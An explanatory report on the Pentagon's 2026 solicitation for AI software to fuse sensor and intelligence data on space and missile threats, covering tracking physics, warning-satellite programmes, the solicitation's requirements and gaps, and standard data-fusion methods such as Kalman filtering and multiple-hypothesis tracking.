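# The Pentagon's search for AI to identify space and missile threats

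## How are missile launches and satellites watched today?

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. The software is meant to combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into one current picture of space and missile threats, and issue alerts with confidence scores. Companies had until 24 September to respond, as Peck reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

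The United States already uses satellites, radars and telescopes to watch missile launches and track other satellites. Each sensor measures only part of what a commander needs to know, and the readings travel through different systems. How much the new software could add depends on what the sensors measure and where their readings go.

### One missile, from launch to impact

Take an intercontinental ballistic missile that someone fires at a target 10,000 km away. The flight lasts about half an hour.

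In the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes and push it to about 7 km per second, some twenty times the speed of sound. The exhaust is hot enough for satellites to detect from geosynchronous orbit, where they circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same region. Rabie (2026), in *Space Force Just Retired the Satellites That Watched for World War III*, puts that orbit at 35,888 km. Infrared sensors detect the plume's heat against the background of the Earth, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A single satellite records the plume's direction and brightness over time, but not its distance. Two satellites at different angles can triangulate its position in three dimensions. Changes in brightness also help analysts tell one type of missile from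 another, since engines differ in how long and how intensely they burn.

Then the engines cut out and the plume ends. In the midcourse phase, which takes up most of the half hour, the warhead coasts through space. Gravity alone shapes its path, so anyone who knows its position and velocity at burnout can calculate where it will come down. But on the most fuel-efficient path over 10,000 km, an error of one metre per second in the burnout speed moves the predicted impact point by about 6 km. A first estimate from infrared data therefore identifies only a region where the warhead could land, and later measurements have to narrow it.

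Those measurements come mostly from ground radars. A radar sends a radio pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after 20 milliseconds, the pulse has travelled 6,000 km and the object is 3,000 km away. The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing and height, and the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Successive readings build a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and motion.

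The horizon limits radar coverage. The warhead in the example climbs to about 1,300 km, where it slows to roughly 5.5 km per second. Even at that height, it is below the horizon for any radar more than about 3,800 km away along the Earth's surface. The United States therefore put its large warning radars far out along the likely approaches, in Alaska, Greenland and England as well as in California and Massachusetts. The missile can still go unmeasured by any sensor for minutes between burnout and the first radar echo. Decoys can also travel beside the warhead during midcourse.

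Re-entry begins at about 100 km and lasts a minute or less. Air resistance heats the warhead until it glows, so infrared sensors can detect it again. Radars near the target can also track its descent, but by then a defender has only seconds left.

Newer hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn within the atmosphere, so their speed and heading at burnout do not determine where they will land. They also fly low, so they stay below a ground radar's horizon for longer. After burnout, they give off heat only from their passage through the air, and this heat is much fainter than a rocket plume's. GAO notes that Russia and China have both demonstrated such missiles, and that current warning satellites do not easily detect, identify or track them.

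### Satellites, and the gaps between sightings

Satellites are easier to watch than missiles in that they stay up for years in regular orbits, but nobody observes most of them most of the time. The Pentagon calls the whole task space domain awareness, which means knowing what is in orbit, who owns it, what it is doing and what it may do next.

Radars do most of the tracking of satellites in low orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km. A satellite there circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half to two hours and crosses the sky quickly. According to GAO, a low satellite can observe any one patch of ground for about 10 minutes. The same geometry limits how long a radar on that patch can observe the satellite.

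A radar pulse spreads out on its way to a satellite, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. An echo from geosynchronous orbit is more than a million times weaker than one from 1,000 km. Trackers therefore rely heavily on telescopes for high orbits. A telescope detects sunlight reflected by the satellite and measures its direction and brightness, but not its distance. A ground-based telescope also needs a dark, clear sky.

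Between sightings, software predicts where each satellite should be. The prediction holds as long as the satellite does not fire its thrusters. If it speeds up by one metre per second, it rises into a slightly higher and slower orbit and falls behind its predicted position by about 260 km a day. A telescope pointed at that position two days later will show nothing there, but may pick up an unknown object elsewhere. An analyst then has to work out whether that object is the missing satellite.

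New sensors should narrow the gap. The Space Force's Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability will track objects in geosynchronous orbit from three radar sites, in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the first site passed a development milestone in November 2025, although the radar software was still immature. DIU has also asked industry for satellites that can photograph other satellites in geosynchronous orbit from close by, to fill a gap in awareness of that region, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Wants Space-Based Commercial Imagery Solutions For Domain Awareness In GEO*. The Pentagon has since chosen Northrop Grumman and True Anomaly to build such "space-to-space" surveillance satellites by 2028, according to Livingstone's *Space Force picks two companies to build new ‘space-to-space’ satellites by 2028* (2026).

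### The warning satellites and their replacements

For decades, infrared detection of missile launches depended on the Defense Support Program, whose first satellite went up in 1970. Albon (2026) writes in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the programme's aim was to discourage a Soviet first strike. It grew to 23 satellites, and in 1991 operators used them to detect shorter-range missiles in Iraq during the Gulf War. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 and moved them to a higher "graveyard" orbit, away from working satellites.

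The older satellites had lasted far longer than planned. According to The Space Review, the Air Force expected in 1996 to launch the first successor in 2002 and finish the replacement by 2010, but GAO dates the first launch to 2011. The successor, the Space Based Infrared System, is now the main source of warning from space. It consists of six satellites in geosynchronous orbit and four sensors aboard other satellites, whose highly elliptical orbits keep them over the far north for long periods.

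Having so few satellites makes the network fragile. According to GAO, each one is a high-value target, and an attacker always knows where to find it. The Pentagon's answer is to add layers of cheaper satellites closer to the Earth, where losing one matters less. Being closer also helps with detecting dim hypersonic missiles, because a sensor 1,000 km from a hot object receives nearly 1,300 times as much of its heat as it would from 35,888 km. But operators need hundreds of these lower satellites to keep the whole globe in view, and they have to distinguish targets from a background that moves quickly beneath the satellites.

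| System | Orbit | Size | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | 23 launched over its life | Retirement complete in September 2026 |
| Space Based Infrared System | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 6 satellites and 4 hosted sensors | In service |
| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Geosynchronous and polar | 2 of each planned | First satellite complete; polar pair in doubt |
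| Resilient Missile Warning/Missile Tracking | Medium | 24 to 36 planned | First launch due in spring 2027 |
| Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture | Low | At least 300 to 500 planned | Launches of operational satellites began in September 2025 |

The dates in this plan have changed often. The contractor finished the first next-generation geosynchronous satellite in January 2026, but GAO reported in July that a queue for rockets had delayed its launch to October 2026 at the earliest. A year before, Albon (2025), in *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, had given March 2026 as the earliest date. 林 (2026), in *美太空軍退役逾半世紀預警衛星 新世代部署延宕恐現戰力空窗*, a Taiwanese report from November that draws on the Arms Control Association, still describes the launch as delayed and mentions 2029 as the latest date. That second-hand date is much later than GAO's, so it is best read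 as an outer limit.

The two polar satellites are scheduled to launch in September 2028 and September 2030, but the Space Force has proposed ending the programme because it expects the lower layers to cover the poles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program* quotes the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, as saying that work continues on schedule. The proposal depends on satellites that are running late. Those in medium orbit have slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027, which a Space Force official attributed to supply chains and technical trouble, according to MeriTalk.

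The low layer is the furthest along and also the hardest to judge. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, buys the layer's satellites in batches every two years because each satellite lasts only about five. Trial satellites began launching in 2023, and the first ones meant for real use followed in September 2025, according to GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026). The agency expects full capability only with a later batch, which begins launching in 2029. In July 2026, it awarded two companies $1.75 billion for more tracking satellites to support Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, according to *Space Force agency awards tech companies $1.75 billion contract for missile warning* (Stassis, 2026).

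The trial batch produced modest results. The agency had planned one large test in which the satellites would find an advanced threat such as a hypersonic missile without any prompt, follow it and pass the track through relay satellites to the ground. It later cut this down to a series of separate demonstrations. An agency official told GAO that the satellites had followed a short-range ballistic missile through its flight and sent raw data to the ground. Such a missile is an easier target than the advanced threats that justified the programme. GAO found that the agency overestimated how ready some of its technology was, and that military commands knew too little about when, or whether, the promised capabilities would arrive.

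### From the sensor to the commander

Satellites send their infrared readings to ground stations, where crews decide whether a hot spot is a missile. It is often something else. Albon mentions that the old Defense Support Program sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. If the crew judges the launch to be real, it sends out a warning with the place, the time and the likely direction of flight. The US tries to confirm infrared detections with a second kind of sensor, radar, because whatever causes a false heat signal is unlikely to cause a false radar echo as well.

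The warning then goes out through more than one system. Combs reports in *Distinguished Defense Support Program Satellite Retires From USSF* that in 2023 a single unit, Space Delta 4, ran both infrared constellations. Warnings of missiles within a region of operations went through the Theater Event System, and warnings of strategic attack went through the Ballistic Missile Defense System. According to Defense Daily, recipients of warnings from the Space Based Infrared System include the president, the secretary of defense, the intelligence agencies and the combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or in a field such as space.

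The low-orbit layer will have a chain of its own, with more of the work done by software. As GAO sets it out, the planned sequence is:

1. A processor aboard the satellite searches the raw images for possible missiles and forms a two-dimensional track: position, motion across the field of view, and brightness.
2. The satellite sends the track to the ground as a standard message, either directly or through other satellites.
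3. A ground system from the company that built the satellite receives the message and relays it to a common ground system.
4. The common system forwards the flat track to military and intelligence leaders. It also combines tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional one.

All four steps have to run in near real time. Missile tracking requires a three-dimensional track, which no single satellite can supply.

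After a warning, the military relies on command and control (C2), the people, rules and software that turn information into orders to forces and weapons. In a missile attack, C2 determines who confirms the launch, who must be told, who may order an interceptor to fire, and which network carries the order. When a satellite behaves oddly, C2 determines who requests further observation and who may move a US satellite out of the way. C2 can fail even when the sensors work well, because a correct warning can go to the wrong people or arrive in a format the next system cannot read.

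The new deep-space radar shows how hard such links are to make. Its managers planned to connect it by June 2025 to both the military's store of data on objects in orbit and a missile defence system. The first connection took until November 2025, which officials told GAO was because of trouble joining a classified network and delays by the programme that runs the data store. The second was postponed to June 2026 to fit the Missile Defense Agency's timetable. These delays kept the data from some users even though the radar site had already been shown to work.

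In June 2026, DIU and the Space Force asked for prototype software to create a "unified data fabric" for tactical command and control, according to Govly's *USSF Solicits Prototype Software for Tactical C2 Data Fabric Integration* (2026). The request also suggests that the Space Force does not yet have its data in one place. DIU opened its September notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with the complaint that threat information "is spread across a variety of sources".

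### What the Defense Innovation Unit does

The Pentagon set up DIU in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring in products from companies that do not normally sell to the military. DIU commands no forces and operates no warning sensors. It publishes a problem, invites short proposals, and asks the more promising bidders for a fuller pitch. It then pays the winners to build a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order the product in quantity without another competition, and DIU warns bidders that this order could be much larger than the prototype agreement.

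DIU now works regularly on space projects. It has prototyped commercial software for tracking objects in orbit and says it plans to demonstrate the software with a military cell that works with commercial operators. In February 2026, it sought low-cost sensors for tracking hypersonic and ballistic missiles, with a demonstration in orbit to follow within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The September request is only for software, which will have to work with whatever data the sensors and networks in use at the time provide.

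## What has the Pentagon asked companies to build?

DIU described what it wants in a one-page online solicitation, a public request for companies to propose a product. The solicitation opens with three problems DIU sees in operators' current tools. The first is difficulty distinguishing closely spaced objects, which are so near one another that a sensor registers them as one or confuses their tracks. The second is difficulty tracking "emerging threats", which could mean new types of weapon or attacks that are just beginning. The third is difficulty keeping up to date the threat models, which are computer descriptions of how an enemy's weapons behave.

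DIU does not name these tools or say how often they fail, so an outsider cannot tell how much better a new product would have to be.

### What goes in and what comes out

The software has to take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data (maps and other information about places) and classified intelligence reports. A radar track is a short, timestamped row of numbers, while an intelligence report is prose and may be days old. The hope is that connecting the two will make the data more useful. For example, if a report mentions a coming missile test and a satellite image shows fuel trucks at the launch site, a flash of heat there an hour later is much easier to interpret.

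DIU also wants software that finds hidden patterns and predicts how threats will behave, "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". It cites no evidence that any product can do this. A year earlier, the call for research proposals *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025) still asked bidders to assess whether "predictive threat analytics" was feasible.

Bidders may choose their own methods. DIU mentions machine learning, computer vision, predictive analytics, "semantic technologies" and knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as which country owns a satellite and which ground station controls it. DIU does not ask for a large language model, although the software will have to extract facts from written reports.

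The results must be available both as displays that frontline operators can read at a glance and through APIs (application programming interfaces, which let programs exchange data), so that other computers can use them for automated command and control. DIU wants the alerts to work with or without a person's approval. An operator may notice that an alert makes no sense, but a program will follow its rules and pass the error on unless somebody has written a check for it.

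In its solicitation, DIU asked for open standards and non-proprietary output formats, not the "open-source system" that Peck wrote it was aiming for. An open standard is a published specification that any company can follow, even if it keeps its own code secret. *Software Development and Open Source Software* (Sherman, 2022), a memo by the Pentagon's chief information officer at the time, defines open-source software as software whose source code users may study, change and redistribute. It adds that code for critical military technology is generally unsuitable for such release. A bidder could still build on open-source components.

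Open standards would help the Pentagon connect the software to its existing systems and replace one company's component with another's. For the same reason, DIU wants the software in separate packages that engineers can upgrade one at a time.

### Confidence scores and the evidence behind them

Outputs must come with a confidence score, transparent reasoning and provenance. For an alert that a foreign satellite has begun to approach an American one, the confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely the alert is to be correct, say 85%. The reasoning might be that the satellite's orbit has changed by more than natural forces can explain. Provenance is the record of the data behind the alert, such as two radar passes and one telescope image, and of how that data was processed.

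Provenance records help an analyst catch the common mistake of treating one alert as confirmation of another when both rest on the same radar reading. But the records can also reveal secrets. DIU wants access controls for work with several partners, and a partner allowed to see an alert might not be allowed to know that it is based on an intelligence report. The developers would have to hide part of the record from some users, who would then have less information to check the alert against.

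DIU does not define "transparent". A list of the evidence might be enough, or DIU may expect an account of every step from the data to the conclusion.

Bidders must provide "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded, for instance because a sensor has failed or an enemy is jamming it. This requirement is in tension with the confidence scores, because poor data should usually lower a system's confidence. If two objects are too close for any available sensor to separate, the score should be low, and tuning the software to produce high scores anyway would make it less trustworthy. DIU presumably wants software that gets more out of poor data by combining sources. That is reasonable, but how well it works depends on whether the other sources hold the missing information.

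### What bidders must have and what only helps

DIU lists what "compelling solutions must have" and then a second set of features, called differentiators, that count in a bidder's favour.

| Matter | Required | Counts in a bidder's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 seconds from arrival of data to display or query, with a goal of 2 | Proof of less than 2 seconds at peak load |
| Accuracy | Confidence scores, and documents that let the government evaluate the models and their data | Tests on representative cases, and benchmarks that show gains over existing systems |
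| Future threats | Nothing specific | Synthetic data, simulation or digital models of threats |
| Upkeep | Components that engineers can upgrade separately | Automated monitoring and retraining |
| Long-term use | A clear path from prototype to lasting use | Round-the-clock availability and quick repairs |

DIU's required and differentiator lists both include storing several years' data, but they differ greatly on accuracy. A company can meet every item on the required list without measuring how often its software is right. Peck reported that contractors "should demonstrate" significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but DIU lists such proof only as a differentiator.

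One argument for this leniency is that a company new to defence work has probably never had access to classified sensor data, so it could not have tested its product on them. If DIU demanded results from such tests at the start, it would mostly hear from firms that already hold the contracts. DIU also expects bidders to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, so evidence of how well the software handles secret reports will mostly have to come after the first demonstrations.

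Developers could fill part of the gap with synthetic data, which are computer-generated readings such as the radar echoes that a new missile and its decoys might produce. They need such data because nobody has recorded an intercontinental nuclear attack. But simulated readings reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulator, so good results on them are weaker evidence that a system works than good results on data from real flights.

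### Threat models that change in real time

DIU says the software will "continuously update weapons-system performance models in real time". It does not say whose weapons it means, but its complaint about outdated threat models suggests enemy ones, which is the reading used here. The sentence appears in the general product description and matches nothing on the list of requirements, so it is unclear how much this capability will count in the competition.

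This would be a large change from how the Pentagon has made such models until now, which GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) describes. Intelligence analysts first write an assessment of a particular missile, covering its size, performance and signature (how it appears to a sensor). The Missile Defense Agency then builds a computer model from the assessment. It uses the models to design and test its weapons, and as the basis for discrimination, the task of telling a warhead from decoys, debris and spent rocket parts. An out-of-date model can therefore lead a defender to shoot at the wrong object.

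Officials told GAO that a missile assessment usually took months and sometimes a year or longer. The workload was also growing, as ballistic missile flight tests worldwide rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016. While the Missile Defense Agency waited for new assessments, it used some written between 2014 and 2016 to make some design decisions.

In May 2022, the agency and the intelligence community set up a permanent programme to build threat models jointly, and GAO now considers all three of its recommendations implemented. DIU's 2026 complaint suggests that the models still lag behind, although DIU may be referring to other models.

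Continuous updating might work roughly like this. The stored model of a missile gives its first stage a burn time of 170 seconds, and infrared satellites then record a launch in which the stage burns for 185 seconds. The software revises the model and uses the new burn time at the next launch. But the extra 15 seconds could mean that the missile is a new version, that it is a different missile, or that the satellite mismeasured when burnout occurred. If the software picks the wrong explanation, it corrupts a model that had been right and carries the error into every later prediction.

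Human review is meant to catch such errors. Under the policy that GAO described in 2019, the Defense Intelligence Agency had to validate every threat model by checking how well it matched the real weapon. Much of this checking had not been done at the time, partly because the intelligence agencies knew too little about how the Missile Defense Agency used the models. Officials could hardly do a full review of a model that changes after every launch. They could let the software propose changes for a person to approve, or let it make small changes within fixed limits. DIU does not say which it prefers.

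### Working out who did it

DIU also wants faster attribution, which it describes as assigning events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns". Detection means finding that something happened, classification means working out what kind of event it was, and attribution means identifying the country, unit or machine responsible.

A missile's launch site sometimes shows who fired it. A missile that rises from a known silo field almost certainly belongs to the country that owns the field, but one that rises from the open ocean probably came from a submarine, and its heat alone may not show whose. Satellite failures are harder to attribute. If a satellite stops transmitting, the cause could be a broken part, a solar storm, a jammer on the ground or another satellite nearby, and the sensors may record only that the signal stopped. To identify who was responsible, an analyst needs other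 evidence, such as which satellites were close by and whether an intelligence report had mentioned a jammer in the area.

That explains why DIU wants intelligence reports and sensor data in one system. It also makes a mistake more dangerous, because a commander who trusts a wrong attribution may act against a country that did nothing.

### Five seconds, and when the clock starts

The limit on latency, or delay, is 5 seconds, which DIU calls the "threshold", and the goal is 2 seconds, which it calls the "objective". In Pentagon usage, the threshold is the minimum acceptable performance. A Department of Defense glossary defines the objective as the point beyond which further improvement is not worth the extra money.

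An object moving at 7 km per second covers 35 km in 5 seconds and 14 km in 2. For a coasting warhead, the delay matters less than those distances suggest, because its path is predictable and software can calculate where it is now from where it was 5 seconds ago. If the speed estimate is wrong by 10 metres per second, that will add only 50 metres to the error in the calculated position.

A hypersonic glider is less predictable. If it starts to turn at three times the acceleration of gravity, it will be about 60 metres from its expected position after 2 seconds and about 370 metres after 5. The stricter goal therefore matters most for weapons that manoeuvre.

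Five seconds is about 0.3% of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, a short delay for a crew that has to warn the president, but it would be far too slow for steering an interceptor in its last moments. DIU's June request for a tactical data fabric, *Hydra*, requires processing in less than a second so that sensors can direct weapons in real time. The looser limit in September suggests that DIU mainly wants the new software to inform decisions, though the solicitation does not rule out other uses.

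The 2-second goal covers only the time after the data arrive. Before that, a sensor has to observe the object, and its readings have to pass through relay satellites, ground stations and classified networks. If this takes 30 seconds, a missile moving at 7 km per second will have travelled 210 km. A system could meet the goal even if a telescope image reached it three hours late.

The latency requirement covers only the time until data appear on a display or become available to a query. DIU asks bidders to "improve" the time taken by the harder work of detection, classification and attribution, but gives no figure. A product could show a new object within 2 seconds, take ten minutes to identify it, and still meet the latency requirement as written.

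### How much data would flow in

The normal flow is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes a minute. *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (Jamison, 2026) correctly gives the burst rate per minute. Peck wrote only "up to five gigabytes", and Libertad Digital's *El Pentágono recurre a la IA para identificar amenazas espaciales* (2026), which drew on Peck's report, also omitted the unit of time. The unit matters because 5 gigabytes spread over an hour would need a connection of only 11 megabits per second.

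The normal data flow is about 3 to 4 megabits per second. Bursts run at about 670 megabits per second, or about 170 to 250 times the normal rate. During a burst, more than 400 megabytes of new data would arrive within the 5-second limit.

The normal data rate is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly what streaming one high-definition video uses, although DIU writes of "massive streams" of data. An infrared camera with a million pixels, 2 bytes per pixel and ten images a second would produce 1.2 gigabytes of raw data a minute, at least 40 times the entire normal flow. If a message reporting a finished track needs 200 bytes, the normal flow has room for 100,000 to 150,000 of them a minute.

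The figures probably mean that the software would normally receive data that other systems have already processed, with images, video or rawer readings arriving in bursts. DIU does not confirm this, and the figures might instead apply to a small prototype or a single feed. But the inference fits the design of the newer warning satellites, which turn images into tracks before sending data to the ground. It also fits a remark by Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman, who told a conference in March 2026 that organisations do not necessarily want to share raw data, partly because of classification, according to isstracker.pl's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026).

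If the inference is right, it limits what the new software could do about closely spaced objects. If a satellite's own processor merges two objects into one track, the message that reaches the ground contains data on only one object, without the details that might have separated them. The software could recover the second object only if another sensor had picked it up or someone sent the original images.

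Storage should be cheap. The normal flow is 10 to 16 terabytes a year, which fits on a single large hard drive. Bursts would raise the total, since one hour at the peak rate brings in 300 gigabytes, as much as a week or more of normal traffic.

### What the solicitation leaves out

DIU gives no budget, number of planned awards or deadline for a working prototype, and it does not say which sensors or databases the software would connect to. Its numerical performance targets cover only speed and volume, not accuracy, false alarms or missed threats, so software that was usually wrong could meet them.

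DIU was more specific in the Hydra request. It named the Space Force as the user and set goals for 6, 12 and 18 months. By 18 months, the software should link at least three of the service's mission deltas, the units that carry out its operations. DIU and the Space Force had chosen three companies by early December 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026).

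DIU mentions only "frontline operators" and automated systems as users of the Synthesis Engine. Without a more specific user, it is hard to say what rate of false alarms would be acceptable. An analyst who studies satellites over several weeks has time to check a dozen doubtful alerts a day, but a missile warning crew has only minutes, and a false alarm from the crew could reach the president.

Some of the missing details may exist but not be public. DIU promises a letter with "expanded details" to the companies it invites to the second round. It may also consider accuracy targets too sensitive to publish, because an adversary would learn from them how good the system has to be.

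## How does software combine readings from many sensors into one picture?

Data fusion combines readings from several sources into one estimate of what is there and what it is doing. Tracking software has followed much the same steps for decades, and even the newest machine-learning systems keep most of them. The arithmetic for a single object takes three lines, but working out which readings belong to the same object is much harder, especially when some of them are paragraphs of text.

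### From readings to an alert

A typical system repeats these steps whenever new data arrive:

1. It converts all readings to one clock and one set of coordinates. An object moving at 7 km per second covers 700 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a small clock error puts a reading in the wrong place.
2. It predicts where each known object should be at the time of the reading, and how far off that prediction could be.
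3. It matches readings to tracks, a step that engineers call data association.
4. It updates each matched track with the new reading.
5. It starts new tracks for readings that match nothing, and drops tracks that have become too uncertain.
6. It classifies the objects, for example as satellites or rocket stages.
7. It issues an alert if an object's identity or behaviour meets a set condition.

When software starts a new track, it has to balance speed against false alarms. In *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking toolkit Stone Soup, the tracker needs five readings that fit together before it confirms a new object. This keeps out most false echoes. But if a radar looked at the same patch of sky every 10 seconds, the rule would delay a real missile's track until 40 seconds after the first echo.

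An object's path is often not enough to classify it. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016), for example, adds intercepted radar and radio signals to the tracks, because the type of transmitter helps to identify the platform that carries it. According to the paper, a fusion centre may receive anything from the raw signal to a finished label such as a threat category. If only the label arrives, the software cannot check it against the signal.

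### Updating one estimate

The standard tool for the update is the Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the new reading and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives the general form with matrices. For a single number, such as the distance to an object, it comes down to this:

K = P / (P + R)

x′ = x + K (z − x)

P′ = (1 − K) P

Here x is the predicted distance and P is its variance, the square of its standard error (the typical size of the error). The new reading is z, with variance R. K is the gain, a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. The updated distance is x′, with variance P′.

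Suppose one sensor puts an object at 100 km with a standard error of 10 km, and another puts it at 106 km with a standard error of 2 km. With the first report as the prediction, its variance P is 100 and the second report's variance R is 4. The gain is 100/104, or about 0.96, so the estimate moves 96% of the way from 100 to 106 km and ends at 105.8 km. Its variance is 3.85, which gives a standard error of 1.96 km. This is only slightly below the better sensor's 2 km, so the cruder sensor has added very little.

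Between readings, the variance grows again, because any error in the speed estimate builds up and the object may manoeuvre. The software therefore increases P before every update, by an amount that engineers set according to how much they expect the object to manoeuvre. The track will lag behind a missile that turns if they set the amount too low, and jump about with every noisy reading if they set it too high.

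### Which reading belongs to which object?

The calculation above assumed that both sensors had measured the same object. To test this, software divides the gap between the reading and the prediction by their combined standard error:

d = |z − x| / √(P + R)

Here d is the statistical distance, whose general form is called the Mahalanobis distance, and the other symbols are the same as before. In the example, the gap is 6 km and the combined standard error is √104, or 10.2 km, so d is about 0.6. More than half the time, two readings of one object would differ by at least this much. The sensors may therefore have measured one object, but two objects 6 km apart could have produced the same readings.

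Trackers usually set a limit on d, called a gate, and ignore any pair that exceeds it. A gate of 1.96 lets through 95% of correct matches. For the crude sensor's prediction of 100 km, this gate would accept any reading from the better sensor between 80 and 120 km.

If the crude sensor had actually measured a different object, 95 km away, the software would still show one object at 105.8 km with a standard error of 2 km. The object at 95 km would be missing from the picture, and the track would be more than five standard errors away from it. The crude sensor's next reading of that object, at around 95 km, would also pass the gate and seem to confirm the track, so it would take a more precise reading to expose the mistake.

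The Kalman filter gives no warning of this, because the formula for P′ does not contain z. The stated precision therefore depends on the sensors' assumed accuracy, not on how well their readings agree. If the better sensor had reported 118 km, the reading would have passed the gate, and the fused estimate would have been 117.3 km with the same error of 1.96 km.

Wrong matches can also create objects that do not exist. If two infrared satellites each detect two missiles, software can pair their lines of sight in four ways, but only two of the crossings are real positions. *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera* (2026) calls a false crossing a "virtual object". To filter these out, its software compares whole tracks. It normally requires two tracks to overlap for at least a second and to share at least 75% of the sparser track's detections in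 that time, and checks for consistent motion. This works less well when two missiles fly side by side, since their false crossings can also move smoothly.

Statistical distance also favors vague tracks when several tracks compete for one reading, because dividing by a large error makes almost any reading seem close. Suppose a reading lies 3 km from a well-measured track, with a combined error of 2 km, and 20 km from a vague one, with a combined error of 40 km. The statistical distances are 1.5 and 0.5, so the vague track scores as the better match. Yet the exact reading is about seven times as probable under the well-measured track. Many trackers therefore use this probability to choose between matches and keep the distance for the gate.

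Setting the gate takes some judgment. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) uses a limit for some of its camera data that is half the standard 95% value, which its developers found by trial and error in simulations. For other measurements, the software increases the assumed error of a suspicious reading instead of applying a cut-off, so the reading can still affect the estimate but cannot move it far.

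For satellites, the software does much of its matching against a catalogue of known orbits, but a satellite's entry goes out of date when it fires its thrusters. *Space Surveillance with High-Frequency Radar* (2025) handles this by sliding the predicted position forwards or backwards along the orbit until it fits the radar track, and it matched a Starlink satellite this way. The shifted orbit is good enough to identify the satellite but is a poor estimate of its new orbit, which the software has to work out separately.

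### Keeping several explanations open

Sometimes the available data are not enough to show which readings came from the same object. Software that uses multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones the decision. It keeps several complete explanations of the readings so far, each with a probability, and uses later readings to choose between them.

Suppose two satellites pass so close that either of two readings could belong to either satellite. The software keeps both possible pairings, giving one a probability of 55% and the swapped one 45%. The next readings are nine times as likely under the swapped pairing, which raises its probability to 88%. Software that had immediately settled on the first pairing would probably have updated both tracks with the wrong readings. When the software keeps both pairings, however, the picture can change after an operator has seen it. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target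 Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) lists such inconsistencies among the method's drawbacks, along with the large number of hypotheses.

The number of ways to match readings to tracks grows quickly. Three readings can pair with three tracks in 6 ways, or 34 if the sensor may have missed any of the objects and any reading may be false or come from something new. With ten tracks and ten readings, there are 3.6 million complete pairings, or about 235 million if misses are possible. Every hypothesis branches again when the next readings arrive, so two rounds of ten readings allow 13 trillion combinations even without misses. Motro and Ghosh (2019) state in *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* that with N readings, each update multiplies the number of hypotheses by more than N factorial (N × (N − 1) × … × 1).

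No computer can check every possible way of matching sensor readings to objects, so tracking software discards nearly all of them. Gating removes implausible pairs of readings and objects, and an algorithm then finds the most probable combinations of the remaining pairs without listing the rest. Motro and Ghosh sped up this search enough to consider hundreds or thousands of these combinations, called hypotheses, for hundreds of objects in real time. In their simulation with several sensors, keeping more hypotheses clearly improved accuracy.

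Gating saves the least work when objects are close together, because almost every reading then passes the gate of almost every track. The shortcuts can also cause errors in these cases. One filter that Li describes merges estimates that lie close together and adds their weights, which represent the expected number of objects. If it merges the estimates for two real objects, it can still report two objects, but it puts both in the same place. A tracker may therefore fail to separate objects even when the sensor could distinguish them.

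### What machine learning changes

Engineers can train software for several of these steps instead of writing the rules by hand. In images and video, a neural network usually detects the objects and marks each with a box and a score, and the tracker takes the boxes as its readings. For radar, *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to pick out targets among the echoes from waves, and a classical tracker to follow them. The combination beat existing methods in every scenario tested, but the paper leaves closely spaced targets to future work.

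Machine-learning software can also predict motion. Trackers of manoeuvring objects often run several motion models at once, such as constant speed, constant acceleration and a steady turn, and give more weight to whichever best fits the latest readings. *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) adds a transformer trained on radar data to these models. This is a cautious way to use machine learning, because the physical models remain available if the network predicts badly.

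The most ambitious use of AI is in matching sensor readings to objects. Video trackers have long done their matching with hand-written rules based on measures such as how much two bounding boxes overlap. *CAMELTrack* (2025) replaces these rules with a fully trained module. *A Semantic Agent Architecture for Sensor Fusion in Multi-Sensor Space Debris Tracking* (2026) proposes adding language-model agents to a classical tracker so that matching doesn't depend only on geometry and sensor measurements.

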